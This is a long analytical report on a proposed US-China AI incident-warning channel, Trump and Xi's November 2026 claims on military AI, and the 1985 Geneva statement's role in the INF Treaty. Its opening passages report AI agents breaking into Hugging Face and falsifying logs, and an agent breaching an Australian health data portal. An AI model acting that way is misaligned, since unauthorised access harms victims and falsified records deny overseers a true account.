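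The two governments would have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and experts suggest different tests. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly meet that test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in might well fall short of that standard. Bessent's original proposal covered incidents related to national security, and officials could disagree about whether an attack on a private American company by another company's agents would qualify.

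A low threshold would produce many warnings, and each would reveal something about a weakness in a company's controls. Governments would be tempted to stop sending them, and the people receiving them might stop paying attention. With a high threshold, a warning might come only after the damage was done. One way to reduce the problem would be to send a warning only when the other country could mistake the incident for an attack. The Hugging Face break-in would not meet that test, because the victim was American, but an identical break-in at a Chinese company would. Such cases are quite possible, since Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal there.

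Triolo expects each country to need technical staff for the channel, perhaps in an existing AI safety institution or a new regulator. Someone receiving a warning at night would have to understand which systems were at risk and know whom to call. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should reach the two leaders quickly. The US Treasury and China's economic negotiators arranged the channel, but neither is mainly responsible for defending computer networks, so they would presumably have to hand it to other agencies.

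**Protection of secrets.** A useful warning about the agents at Hugging Face would have had to include how they got in and how to recognise them. Those details could also help a hostile government break in elsewhere, and would reveal how capable OpenAI's newest systems were. The sender could at first share only the affected addresses, the time of the attack and whether the agents were still running, and withhold the technical method until the victim had repaired the weakness. Triolo says the channel's durability will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

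Secrecy also makes a warning harder to believe. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident, so the other side would want evidence. Because the agents at Hugging Face had falsified logs, even an honest government could have had trouble showing what happened. The two countries would probably need to agree in advance which records a company must keep and which of those records the other side's investigators could see. Such an agreement would be close to verification, which both governments would find the hardest part of any AI treaty.

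Companies already use AI models from the other country to defend themselves, which complicates an incident channel that includes only governments. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that when his staff tried to use closed American models to fight the attack, the models' safeguards blocked them. They used an open Chinese model instead.

### The record of earlier crisis lines

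The two countries have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but neither guarantees that the other side will answer. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would talk to them.

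In the best-known recent case, the US Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023. China refused the call, although the line was working. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

American officials tend to see a crisis line as a safety device that both sides should keep open whatever else is happening, while China has withheld contact to show displeasure, as it did after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. China also has a military reason for reluctance, since a reliable line would make American patrols near its coast less dangerous and so perhaps more frequent. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set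 up AI safety channel* (2026). This agreement suggests that they were still dissatisfied with the existing arrangements.

An AI hotline might work somewhat better than the military one. In February 2023, Austin wanted to discuss the Chinese balloon that the United States had just shot down, and China would have seemed to accept the shootdown if it had taken his call. If an American AI agent broke into Chinese systems by accident, Beijing would learn something useful by answering. Making the call would be harder, because the caller would have to admit that a company in its country had lost control of an AI system. Both governments might hesitate to do that, and China might hesitate longer because it guards information about its failures more closely.

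Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. If staff tested the channel every week and exchanged news of minor incidents, a serious warning would seem less like an admission of fault. A government could still stop answering for political reasons, but breaking the weekly routine would itself signal that something was wrong.

### Bessent's speech and the session planned for November

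Bessent described the plans again on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and practices for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

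Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes Bessent in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as saying that the work had begun at Trump's direction. But more than six weeks after the summit, he said the governments were still setting up the channel. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

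The exchange on testing could make the channel more useful. If both countries measured hacking ability similarly, either could warn the other how capable an escaped agent was in terms both understood. Officials could begin by discussing general methods, without sharing results for particular models. The September texts do not mention testing, so Bessent's plan at least added a concrete topic to the agenda.

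The White House described the Board of Trade as operating seven weeks before its inaugural meeting, which China's commerce ministry said took place by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The American claim that the two countries had already "established" the AI dialogue is therefore not proof that the dialogue was working.

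Analysts had expected the next AI session around the Shenzhen summit of 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of Trump and Xi's meeting there promised more cooperation on AI. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported on 21 November that the two governments had confirmed the session for 27 November. It said their teams had been meeting in person and online, within the framework of the economic talks, to settle the agenda and the participants.

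That report came six days before the session planned for 27 November, and it is not established whether the delegations met. Forecasters should therefore treat the session as scheduled but unconfirmed. If it took place, the new dialogue has already continued past the point where the Biden-era talks stopped.

### A ceiling or a first mechanism

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve. The United States leads in AI, he says, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. On that view, neither would want to accept limits that might decide the race, or share much about its best systems. He still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

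Sisson does not expect major breakthroughs either, but told VOA that even a modest agreement could be something to build later cooperation on. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic goal is just to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system. Triolo thinks the channel could be useful even in periods of high tension, when the earlier lines were much less useful. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the dialogue modest so that it does not become an arms-control-style negotiation.

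These analysts mostly agree about what the governments could do in 2026. They disagree about whether that could lead to anything larger, and there is too little evidence to settle the question. McGuire's argument about the race is persuasive when applied to limits on how powerful AI systems may become, but weaker when applied to accidents, because a country that is ahead in AI can still want to know quickly that a foreign AI agent got into its hospitals' systems by mistake.

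The channel's most important effect on the chances of a treaty may come through domestic law. To make the channel work, each government would have to require its companies to detect and report incidents, and the two governments would have to agree on which incidents count as serious. Without such laws, the channel could carry only the warnings that companies chose to give. A binding agreement could later copy these obligations, which would be much easier to accept once companies were already meeting them.

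## Shenzhen, November 2026: military AI and the promised guardrails

Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the leaders of APEC, a forum of Asia-Pacific economies. They talked for about an hour, according to The Straits Times. By the next afternoon, Bessent had claimed an agreement on military AI and Trump had promised "joint guardrails" on the technology. Both would go well beyond September's dialogue and incident channel, but neither appears in any text the two governments issued jointly.

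### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and increases scrutiny of chip exports to several countries, according to Mint. Under the earlier controls, a Chinese company that could not import the chips could still rent them in a data centre abroad, send its data there and get back a trained model. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rule, Global Times (2026) reported.

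The Commerce Department issued the rule restricting China's AI industry, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, was preparing AI talks with He Lifeng at the time. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes Bessent as more hawkish on China than the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who has favoured selling American chips to China.

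The same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether a declaration on AI that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries would affect the summit. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles on AI, according to Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet.

Xi nevertheless raised AI safety with Trump three days after a new restriction. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegates had kept returning to export controls, so this suggests that Beijing no longer insists on progress on chips first. It may simply want American chips less. Bessent said on 20 November that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it was building up its own suppliers. Trump said the same day that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. A deal trading chips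 for safety commitments looked even less likely than in 2024.

### Six statements in two days

| Date | Speaker | Form | Claim about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Xi | Chinese readout | The two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| 19 November | Trump | Speech to APEC leaders | The United States opposes global regulation |
| 19 November | Trump | NBC interview | He and Xi agree that at least minimal limits are good |
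| 19 November | Trump | Fox News interview | Both want regulation for safety and will work on reasonable rules |
| 20 November | Bessent | CNBC interview | Both agree that humans must be involved in military decisions |
| 20 November | Trump | White House press conference | He and Xi will establish "joint guardrails" |

Only Xi's statement comes from an official account of the meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports his view that the countries should "guard against safety risks" of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". China was still using the plainer language on risk that it had adopted in September.

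Xinhua, however, presents the sentence as Xi's statement rather than an agreement between the two presidents. The same account uses "the two sides agreed" for an action plan for the relationship. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's version adds that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no safety mechanism agreed by the leaders.

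But Trump told the APEC leaders in a speech that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported. He called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch.

Trump's account of his conversation with Xi became more ambitious each time he gave it. He told NBC that they had agreed on the value of at least minimal limits. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he answered that they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). He told Fox News that the two countries would work out reasonable rules together, according to *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, a report by 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. Back in Washington on 20 November, he told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us".

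Eight weeks earlier, Trump had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. He can oppose global regulation and still want rules with China, and American diplomats had already made that distinction at the UN in 2025. But China prefers to work through the UN. The phrase "the two of us" describes a bilateral format, which Beijing has accepted for talks but has not publicly accepted for rules.

Trump also had domestic reasons to sound concerned. His party had just lost control of Congress, voters in both parties had turned against the unlimited building of data centres, and a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. A promise of guardrails responds to those pressures even if nobody writes them. NPR reported, in a story carried by KJZZ, that the White House had given no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate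 them or how they would apply.

### Bessent's three versions of the military agreement

Bessent was in the room, which makes him a better witness than most officials who describe summits on television. 聯合新聞網 lists him among the Americans at the meeting, with Lutnick, Greer and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. Wang Yi and He Lifeng were on the Chinese side. The list names no defence official or military officer from either country, though it may be incomplete.

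In an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Three invented cases show why these differences in wording matter.

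| Case | A human in any military decision | No autonomy in major military actions | A human involved in launching a major operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's defences fire automatically at an incoming missile | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A general orders an offensive in which drones choose their own targets | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
| An AI system starts an offensive by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

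The broadest version would require both armed forces to give up automatic defences that work only because they react faster than people can. The two presidents are very unlikely to have agreed to that in an hour that also covered trade, Taiwan, Iran and farm exports, apparently without their defence ministers. The version about launching operations is the most believable, but like the Lima sentence, it would probably require neither country to give up anything.

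Even the narrow version has no agreed meaning, because neither government has said what makes an operation "major". A rule limited to major operations would miss small accidents that could start a crisis. For example, if a patrol drone near Taiwan misread a radar signal and shot down one aircraft, few officers would call it a major operation.

"Involved" is as vague as "human control" was in the Lima sentence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on AI recommendations in wartime. He said China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their opponents, which gives them a reason to keep human involvement brief. He also said experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Negotiators would need them to decide where to set limits.

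China is not known to have publicly confirmed the military agreement. The written statements from the talks do not include it, and no White House readout of the Trump–Xi meeting has been found. China's silence is weak evidence that Bessent was wrong, because Beijing had little reason to embarrass Trump during a friendly visit. Bessent had also raised human judgment in his 10 November speech, so officials may have prepared the point before the leaders met.

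A similar episode in May partly tests Bessent's reliability. He told CNBC on 14 May, during the Beijing summit, that the countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue five days later, but its remarks, as reported in The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, mentioned neither a protocol nor non-state actors. Bessent was right that the leaders had agreed on something, but his description was more specific than what China confirmed. His account of Shenzhen may have the same fault. For example, he could have taken Xi's general call for human control over AI, and Trump's assent to it, as an agreement about weapons.

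### A joint declaration that left AI out

After their separate meetings that day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin were able to issue a joint declaration. Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which does not mention AI. The White House's copy is titled *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), as governments often list themselves first in their own copies of a shared document.

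In the fourth point, the leaders repeat the Reagan–Gorbachev sentence that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. This would have been an obvious place to include human control over nuclear weapons. The United States and China had already accepted the Lima sentence, so adding it would have required only Russia's consent. Russia may have refused, or nobody may have proposed it. Whatever the reason, Trump and Xi did not repeat their countries' only common position on military AI in the summit's one joint document.

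The declaration shows how little a joint text can contain. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the promised nuclear dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has also consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals. Still, a dialogue on nuclear risk could take up AI in early warning and command systems, and it would probably involve officials who know those systems. The AI dialogue is poorly suited to that subject because economic negotiators run it.

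### Wider than Lima, and much less firm

If Bessent's account is accurate, the leaders extended the principle of human control from the use of nuclear weapons to all large military operations. That would be a real advance, because the United States and China are far more likely to use AI in drones, missiles and cyberattacks than in a nuclear launch, and an accident with any of these could lead to conflict between them.

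The Shenzhen claim is clearly a retreat in form from the Lima statement. After Lima, each government published nearly the same sentence, so the United States could quote China's own foreign ministry if China ignored it. For the Shenzhen understanding, the United States could quote only Bessent, who gave several versions of it on American television.

The wording is also weaker, because Bessent spoke of human involvement, whereas the Lima sentence refers to human control. The decision to use nuclear weapons is also a single, recognisable one that very few people can make. Armed forces make thousands of decisions in a conventional war, and a rule would have to define which of them it covers. China took more than a year to accept the simpler sentence. It is hard to believe that it accepted a broader one in any detail during a single meeting, although it could have agreed to the general idea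 and left the detail to officials.

Despite its broad scope, the Shenzhen claim only makes it somewhat more likely that the two governments will discuss conventional weapons in their AI talks, since Bessent has publicly committed himself to the subject. It is not yet evidence that either government would accept a written limit on those weapons.

### The action plan and the meeting in Miami

The firmest result of the bilateral meeting was an agreement, reported by Xinhua, to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability usually means that no nuclear power gains by striking first. Since May, the two governments have used the phrase more loosely to describe a relationship in which they compete without letting disputes escalate. Xi told Trump that disagreements they could not settle at once "should be constructively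 managed", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026).

A plan of this kind could supply what the guardrails lack if it named officials responsible for AI and set them a deadline. But the Chinese account does not specify the plan's subjects, who will write it or when it is due. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams should now communicate more to put the presidents' understandings into practice. A paragraph on AI in the finished plan would at least show which of the Shenzhen claims China recognises.

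The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting in Miami. Trade may take up most of their time, because their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might choose something easy to show results.

The AI session reportedly planned for 27 November would have been officials' first chance to work on the guardrails, but no one has confirmed that it took place. No draft, negotiating team or deadline has become public since the summit, nor has any plan to discuss the guardrails in Miami. The new Congress is another uncertainty. After the summit, Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Charles Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called Trump's meeting with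 Xi and Putin "a historic embarrassment". Democrats may therefore want stricter AI rules but still distrust an agreement that Trump negotiates with Xi.

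## Geneva, November 1985: the Reagan–Gorbachev statement and the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva from 19 to 21 November 1985. It was the first meeting between American and Soviet leaders in six years, according to the Gorbachev Foundation's *35 Years Ago Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan Met in Geneva* (2020). Their joint statement is the best precedent for the hope that a summit text will lead to binding rules, so it matters how much it contributed to the INF Treaty of 1987.

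The two sides were still arguing over the text on the last evening. After dinner Gorbachev said he had told his staff to settle the remaining differences, and Reagan proposed that they say "To hell with the past" and get something done. Rozanne Ridgway of the State Department and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh of the Soviet foreign ministry then negotiated until about six in the morning, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, which draws on the memoir of George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state.

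### The statement clause by clause

In the best-known sentence of their joint statement, the two sides agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (full text in Reagan Library, 1985). They also promised not to seek military superiority, but neither promise required them to give up any weapons.

The clauses on arms negotiations were more practical. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to "accelerate the work" of the talks on nuclear and space weapons, which had begun in March. They called for early progress where they saw common ground, on 50 percent cuts in nuclear arms, "appropriately applied", and on "the idea of an interim INF agreement". INF stands for intermediate-range nuclear forces, mainly missiles that could cross Europe but not the Atlantic. An interim agreement would have set equal limits on them without eliminating them all.

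The wording was cautious. "Appropriately applied" left open which weapons the cuts would cover, and the leaders endorsed only the "idea" of an INF agreement. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a later official history with the treaty text, misquotes the clause as a call for an "interim accord", which makes the commitment sound firmer.

| Subject | What the leaders agreed in 1985 | What followed | Time after the statement |
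|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles | To seek early progress on the idea of an interim agreement | INF Treaty, signed December 1987 | 2 years |
| Strategic (long-range) weapons | To seek early progress on 50 percent cuts | START I treaty, signed July 1991 | 5 years 8 months |
| Weapons in space | To accelerate talks on preventing an arms race | No agreement | – |
| Centres to reduce nuclear risk | To have experts study them | Agreement signed September 1987 | 1 year 10 months |
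| Chemical weapons | To accelerate work on a worldwide ban | Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature January 1993 | 7 years 2 months |
| Military confidence-building in Europe | To help the Stockholm conference finish early | Stockholm Document, September 1986, not legally binding | 10 months |
| Troop cuts in central Europe | To work for results in the Vienna talks | Talks closed in 1989 without agreement | – |
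| Fusion energy | To encourage international research | Agreement to build the ITER reactor, signed November 2006 | 21 years |

Four of these eight clauses led to a binding agreement within eight years, which is a good record for a summit statement. But in most of them, Reagan and Gorbachev were urging faster progress in negotiations that already existed. Before the leaders met, diplomats were working on nuclear and chemical weapons in Geneva, troop numbers in Vienna and confidence-building in Stockholm.

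The risk reduction centres are the main exception, because the leaders asked only for a study, yet the two governments signed an agreement less than two years later. Each government set up an office that could send the other notifications at any hour. Neither had to give up any weapons. The offices soon had regular work, because the INF Treaty required the two countries to exchange their missile data through them.

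### Talks, missiles and a walkout

The dispute over intermediate-range missiles began in the mid-1970s, when the Soviet Union started replacing old missiles with the SS-20. According to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), the SS-20 alarmed western Europe because it carried three warheads up to 5,000 km, and its crews could move it, hide it and fire it quickly. American officials thought their existing weapons were enough to deter its use. West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, disagreed and asked NATO to respond.

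In December 1979 NATO adopted two policies. The United States would negotiate with the Soviet Union for the lowest possible number of these missiles on both sides. It would also deploy 572 of its own in five European countries from the end of 1983, unless the talks removed the need. The 572 would consist of 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, which are slower and fly like small aircraft.

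Formal talks opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981. Reagan had just announced his "zero-zero" offer, under which the United States would cancel its planned missile deployment if the Soviets dismantled all their intermediate-range missiles. Few analysts expected Moscow to give up hundreds of missiles already in place to stop others that had not yet arrived. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) compares the offer to trading "a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds" and calls the early talks "ritualized time-fillers".

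The negotiators disagreed about which weapons to limit and where. The Soviets wanted to count aircraft as well as missiles, and to count British and French nuclear weapons on the American side. They also wanted limits only in Europe, while the Americans wanted them to apply worldwide because the Soviets could quickly move SS-20s from Asia to Europe. The Americans said the Pershing II had a range of 1,800 km, but the Soviets said it was about 2,400 km, enough to reach Moscow from West Germany.

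During a walk in the woods in mid-1982, the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, tried to break the deadlock with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky. He suggested that each side keep 75 launchers in Europe and that the United States give up the Pershing II. An American launcher carried four cruise missiles and an SS-20 carried three warheads, so the Americans would have had 300 warheads in Europe to the Soviets' 225. The Soviets could also have kept 90 SS-20s in Asia. The Pentagon opposed the plan, and Moscow did not support it. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which required it to eliminate all its SS-20s, including those in Asia.

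Soviet leaders apparently hoped that protests and elections in western Europe would stop the American deployment, but the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany in November 1983. The Soviet delegation then walked out of the INF talks, and the Soviet Union also broke off the talks on strategic weapons. No INF negotiations took place in 1984, while the United States went on deploying missiles and the European protest movement faded. By the end of the year, Soviet leaders were quietly signalling that they were ready to return to the talks.

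In January 1985 Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to resume arms talks in three sets, on strategic weapons, intermediate-range missiles, and defence and space. The talks opened in March, the month Gorbachev came to power. The two governments had agreed to consider the three subjects together, so Moscow could hold up a deal on missiles until it got limits on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down missiles, partly from space.

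Gorbachev began to soften the Soviet position before he met Reagan. In October 1985 he suggested that he might accept a separate INF agreement. He also said that British and French weapons were "off the ledger", which Bohlen and colleagues consider his most important concession that autumn. But the State Department's history describes a Soviet plan from the same period that would still have allowed the Soviet Union as many SS-20 warheads as the Americans, British and French had in total. In both accounts, an interim INF agreement was already under discussion when the leaders endorsed the idea in November.

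### The year after the summit

The negotiators exchanged proposals after Geneva. At the end of 1985 the United States suggested a limit of 140 launchers for each side in Europe, with proportionate cuts in Asia. On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev announced a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000, which included removing American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In February the United States proposed a timetable for eliminating these missiles worldwide by the end of 1989.

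Within three months of the summit, both governments had proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in Europe. They still disagreed about missiles in Asia, shorter-range missiles and, above all, SDI. According to *Milestones*, a State Department history, they made no significant progress in any area of arms control that year because the Soviets kept linking the other issues to missile defence.

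Six months after the statement, Reagan considered it a disappointment and thought Moscow was not keeping its promise. In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, he recalled concluding in May 1986 that the Soviets "had not followed up constructively" on the commitments from Geneva, including the one on INF. The directive is a long list of complaints about Soviet conduct, so it shows Reagan's view but isn't an impartial account.

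Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik in October 1986. They agreed that each side could keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles worldwide, none of them in Europe, and Gorbachev accepted inspections on Soviet soil in principle. This settled much of an INF treaty, but Gorbachev insisted on a single package that would also have confined SDI research to the laboratory, and Reagan refused.

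### Untying the package

The Soviet Union separated negotiations on intermediate-range missiles from the dispute over SDI in February 1987, fifteen months after the Geneva statement. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) publishes Soviet and American documents that show how this happened.

Early that month, a group of prominent Americans, including the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, visited Moscow and said that talks would make no progress while the Soviets insisted on the package. On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a memorandum on their visit. Yakovlev argued that a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had badly weakened Reagan and that hardliners were running his administration. If Moscow wanted any arms agreement in Reagan's last two years, it would have to make a major offer. An offer would also distract Europeans from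 Soviet nuclear testing, which was due to resume the next day.

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, met on 26 February. In the record, translated in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, Gorbachev begins by warning that the Geneva talks are heading for a dead end. Gromyko suggests taking the SS-20s out of the package, though he calls it a step backwards. When Yegor Ligachev, another senior party leader, asks what the Soviet Union would lose, Gorbachev replies that it needs the SS-20s to delay SDI.

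Gorbachev seems to have argued himself out of this objection, or to have raised it only for discussion. When the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, mentioned British and French missiles, Gorbachev answered that there would be no war with Britain or France, and that removing the medium-range missiles "would change absolutely nothing here". The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, wanted a concession to make up for the nuclear tests. Gorbachev ended by telling his colleagues to "untie the package". The National Security Archive thinks the leaders had probably settled the matter in private before the meeting.

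The Politburo members discussed SDI, public opinion, nuclear tests and the Pershings at the meeting where they removed the main obstacle to an INF agreement. Nobody in the published record mentioned the 1985 joint statement, which had called for such an agreement.

### From one zero to two

Moscow announced on 28 February that it was ready for a separate agreement. The Americans presented a draft treaty on 4 March, and the Soviets presented theirs on 27 April, according to a negotiating history released by the CIA.

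The talks came to cover more missiles as they went on. When Shultz visited Moscow in April, Gorbachev offered to eliminate shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 km) as well. Shultz could not accept on the spot because his instructions did not cover the offer. Gorbachev also agreed to include the SS-23, a new missile that the Soviets said had a range of only 400 km, below the 500 km minimum. The Soviet Union destroyed 239 of them, and Soviet officers heavily criticised Gorbachev for the concession.

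NATO's foreign ministers supported the wider ban in June after hard argument, with Britain's Margaret Thatcher the most doubtful. In July Gorbachev gave up the 100 warheads he had wanted to keep in Asia. Japanese officials had objected to an agreement that protected Europe but left Japan under threat. The result was the "double global zero", which allowed neither side any intermediate-range or shorter-range missiles anywhere. A complete ban was also easier to check than a limit, because a single missile would prove a violation.

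West Germany owned 72 older Pershing IA missiles, but the United States controlled their nuclear warheads. The Soviets wanted those warheads included in the treaty, but the Americans refused to negotiate about an ally's forces. On 26 August the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, resolved the dispute by promising to dismantle the missiles once the two superpowers had eliminated theirs. His promise was separate from the treaty, so neither side had to give up its position.

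In September 1987 Shultz and Shevardnadze agreed in principle to finish the treaty by the end of the year. The negotiators in Geneva worked almost around the clock for two months and initialled the last texts on the American military aircraft that was taking them to Washington. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty there on 8 December.

The Senate still had to consent to the treaty. Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, opposed it. Sam Nunn, a Democrat, argued that poor drafting, including a double negative, might let the Soviets go on producing a key part of the SS-20. The administration disputed this, but The Foreign Service Journal reports that the negotiators had to return to Geneva for a long session to fix the text. The Senate also required Reagan to get Soviet agreement that the additional documents were as binding as the treaty. On 27 May 1988 it approved the treaty by 93 votes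 to 5, and the treaty entered into force on 1 June.

### What the treaty required

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their intermediate-range missiles within three years and their shorter-range ones within 18 months, and never to make or test either kind again. The National Security Archive gives the number of missiles destroyed.

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
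|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range (over 1,000 km, up to 5,500 km) | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range (500 to 1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The Soviet Union destroyed more than two thirds of the 2,692 missiles eliminated under the treaty. But the treaty did not require either country to destroy the missiles' warheads, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that both countries could adapt them for other weapons.

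Verification began with each side giving the other the coordinates of every base and the number of missiles and launchers there. Inspectors visited the bases between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect to check this information, and other teams watched crews blow up missiles, burn their stages or cut them in half.

After that, each country could make 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years, with up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each country also kept inspectors permanently at the gates of one factory in the other. The Americans chose Votkinsk, where the Soviets assembled a long-range missile with a stage that looked like part of an SS-20, and the Soviets watched a former Pershing motor plant at Magna, Utah. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them.

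No earlier arms control treaty had verification nearly as extensive as the INF Treaty's. In 1985 the leaders had said only that "effective measures for verification" would be agreed during the negotiations. In March 1987 the Americans proposed inspections at any time and place, and were surprised when the Soviets accepted. Gorbachev then offered Shultz more intrusive checks than the Americans were prepared for. The Americans had demanded strict verification for years, but had apparently thought less about having Soviet inspectors at their own sites.

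### Did the statement cause the treaty?

The order of events does not support a strong claim that the statement led to the INF Treaty. Before the statement, the United States and the Soviet Union had resumed talks, and Gorbachev had suggested a separate INF agreement. After it, the talks made little progress for most of a year, and the Soviets removed the main obstacle in 1987 for reasons with no obvious connection to the statement.

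The leaders' promise to meet again is a better argument that Geneva helped produce the INF Treaty, but it is an argument for the meetings, not for the words about nuclear war. In remarks that day, held by the Reagan Library, Reagan said the Geneva talks "should inject a certain momentum" into the negotiations. The next meeting, in Reykjavik, settled most of the numbers for an INF deal. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive argue that the conversations that began at Geneva greatly reduced each side's sense of threat. But the two leaders could have held the same conversations and arranged another summit without writing anything about nuclear war.

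Historians and former officials have several other explanations. The simplest is that Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nitze on INF Terminology* says that Gorbachev reversed or altered many Soviet positions on INF. Reagan had offered zero-zero in 1981, so by 1987 the Soviets had moved much further than the Americans. But Reagan had also become more interested in arms reductions in his second term, and he sometimes overruled his officials. In September 1987 his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted to keep some intermediate-range missiles with non-nuclear warheads, and Reagan refused.

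The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media attributes Gorbachev's policy to his belief that he could reform the economy only by cutting military spending. This explains why he wanted better relations with the West in general, but it explains the INF Treaty less well, because the Soviet Union had already paid for most of the missiles it destroyed and could have saved more by cutting strategic and conventional forces. Also, no one at the Politburo meeting of 26 February talked about saving money on the SS-20s.

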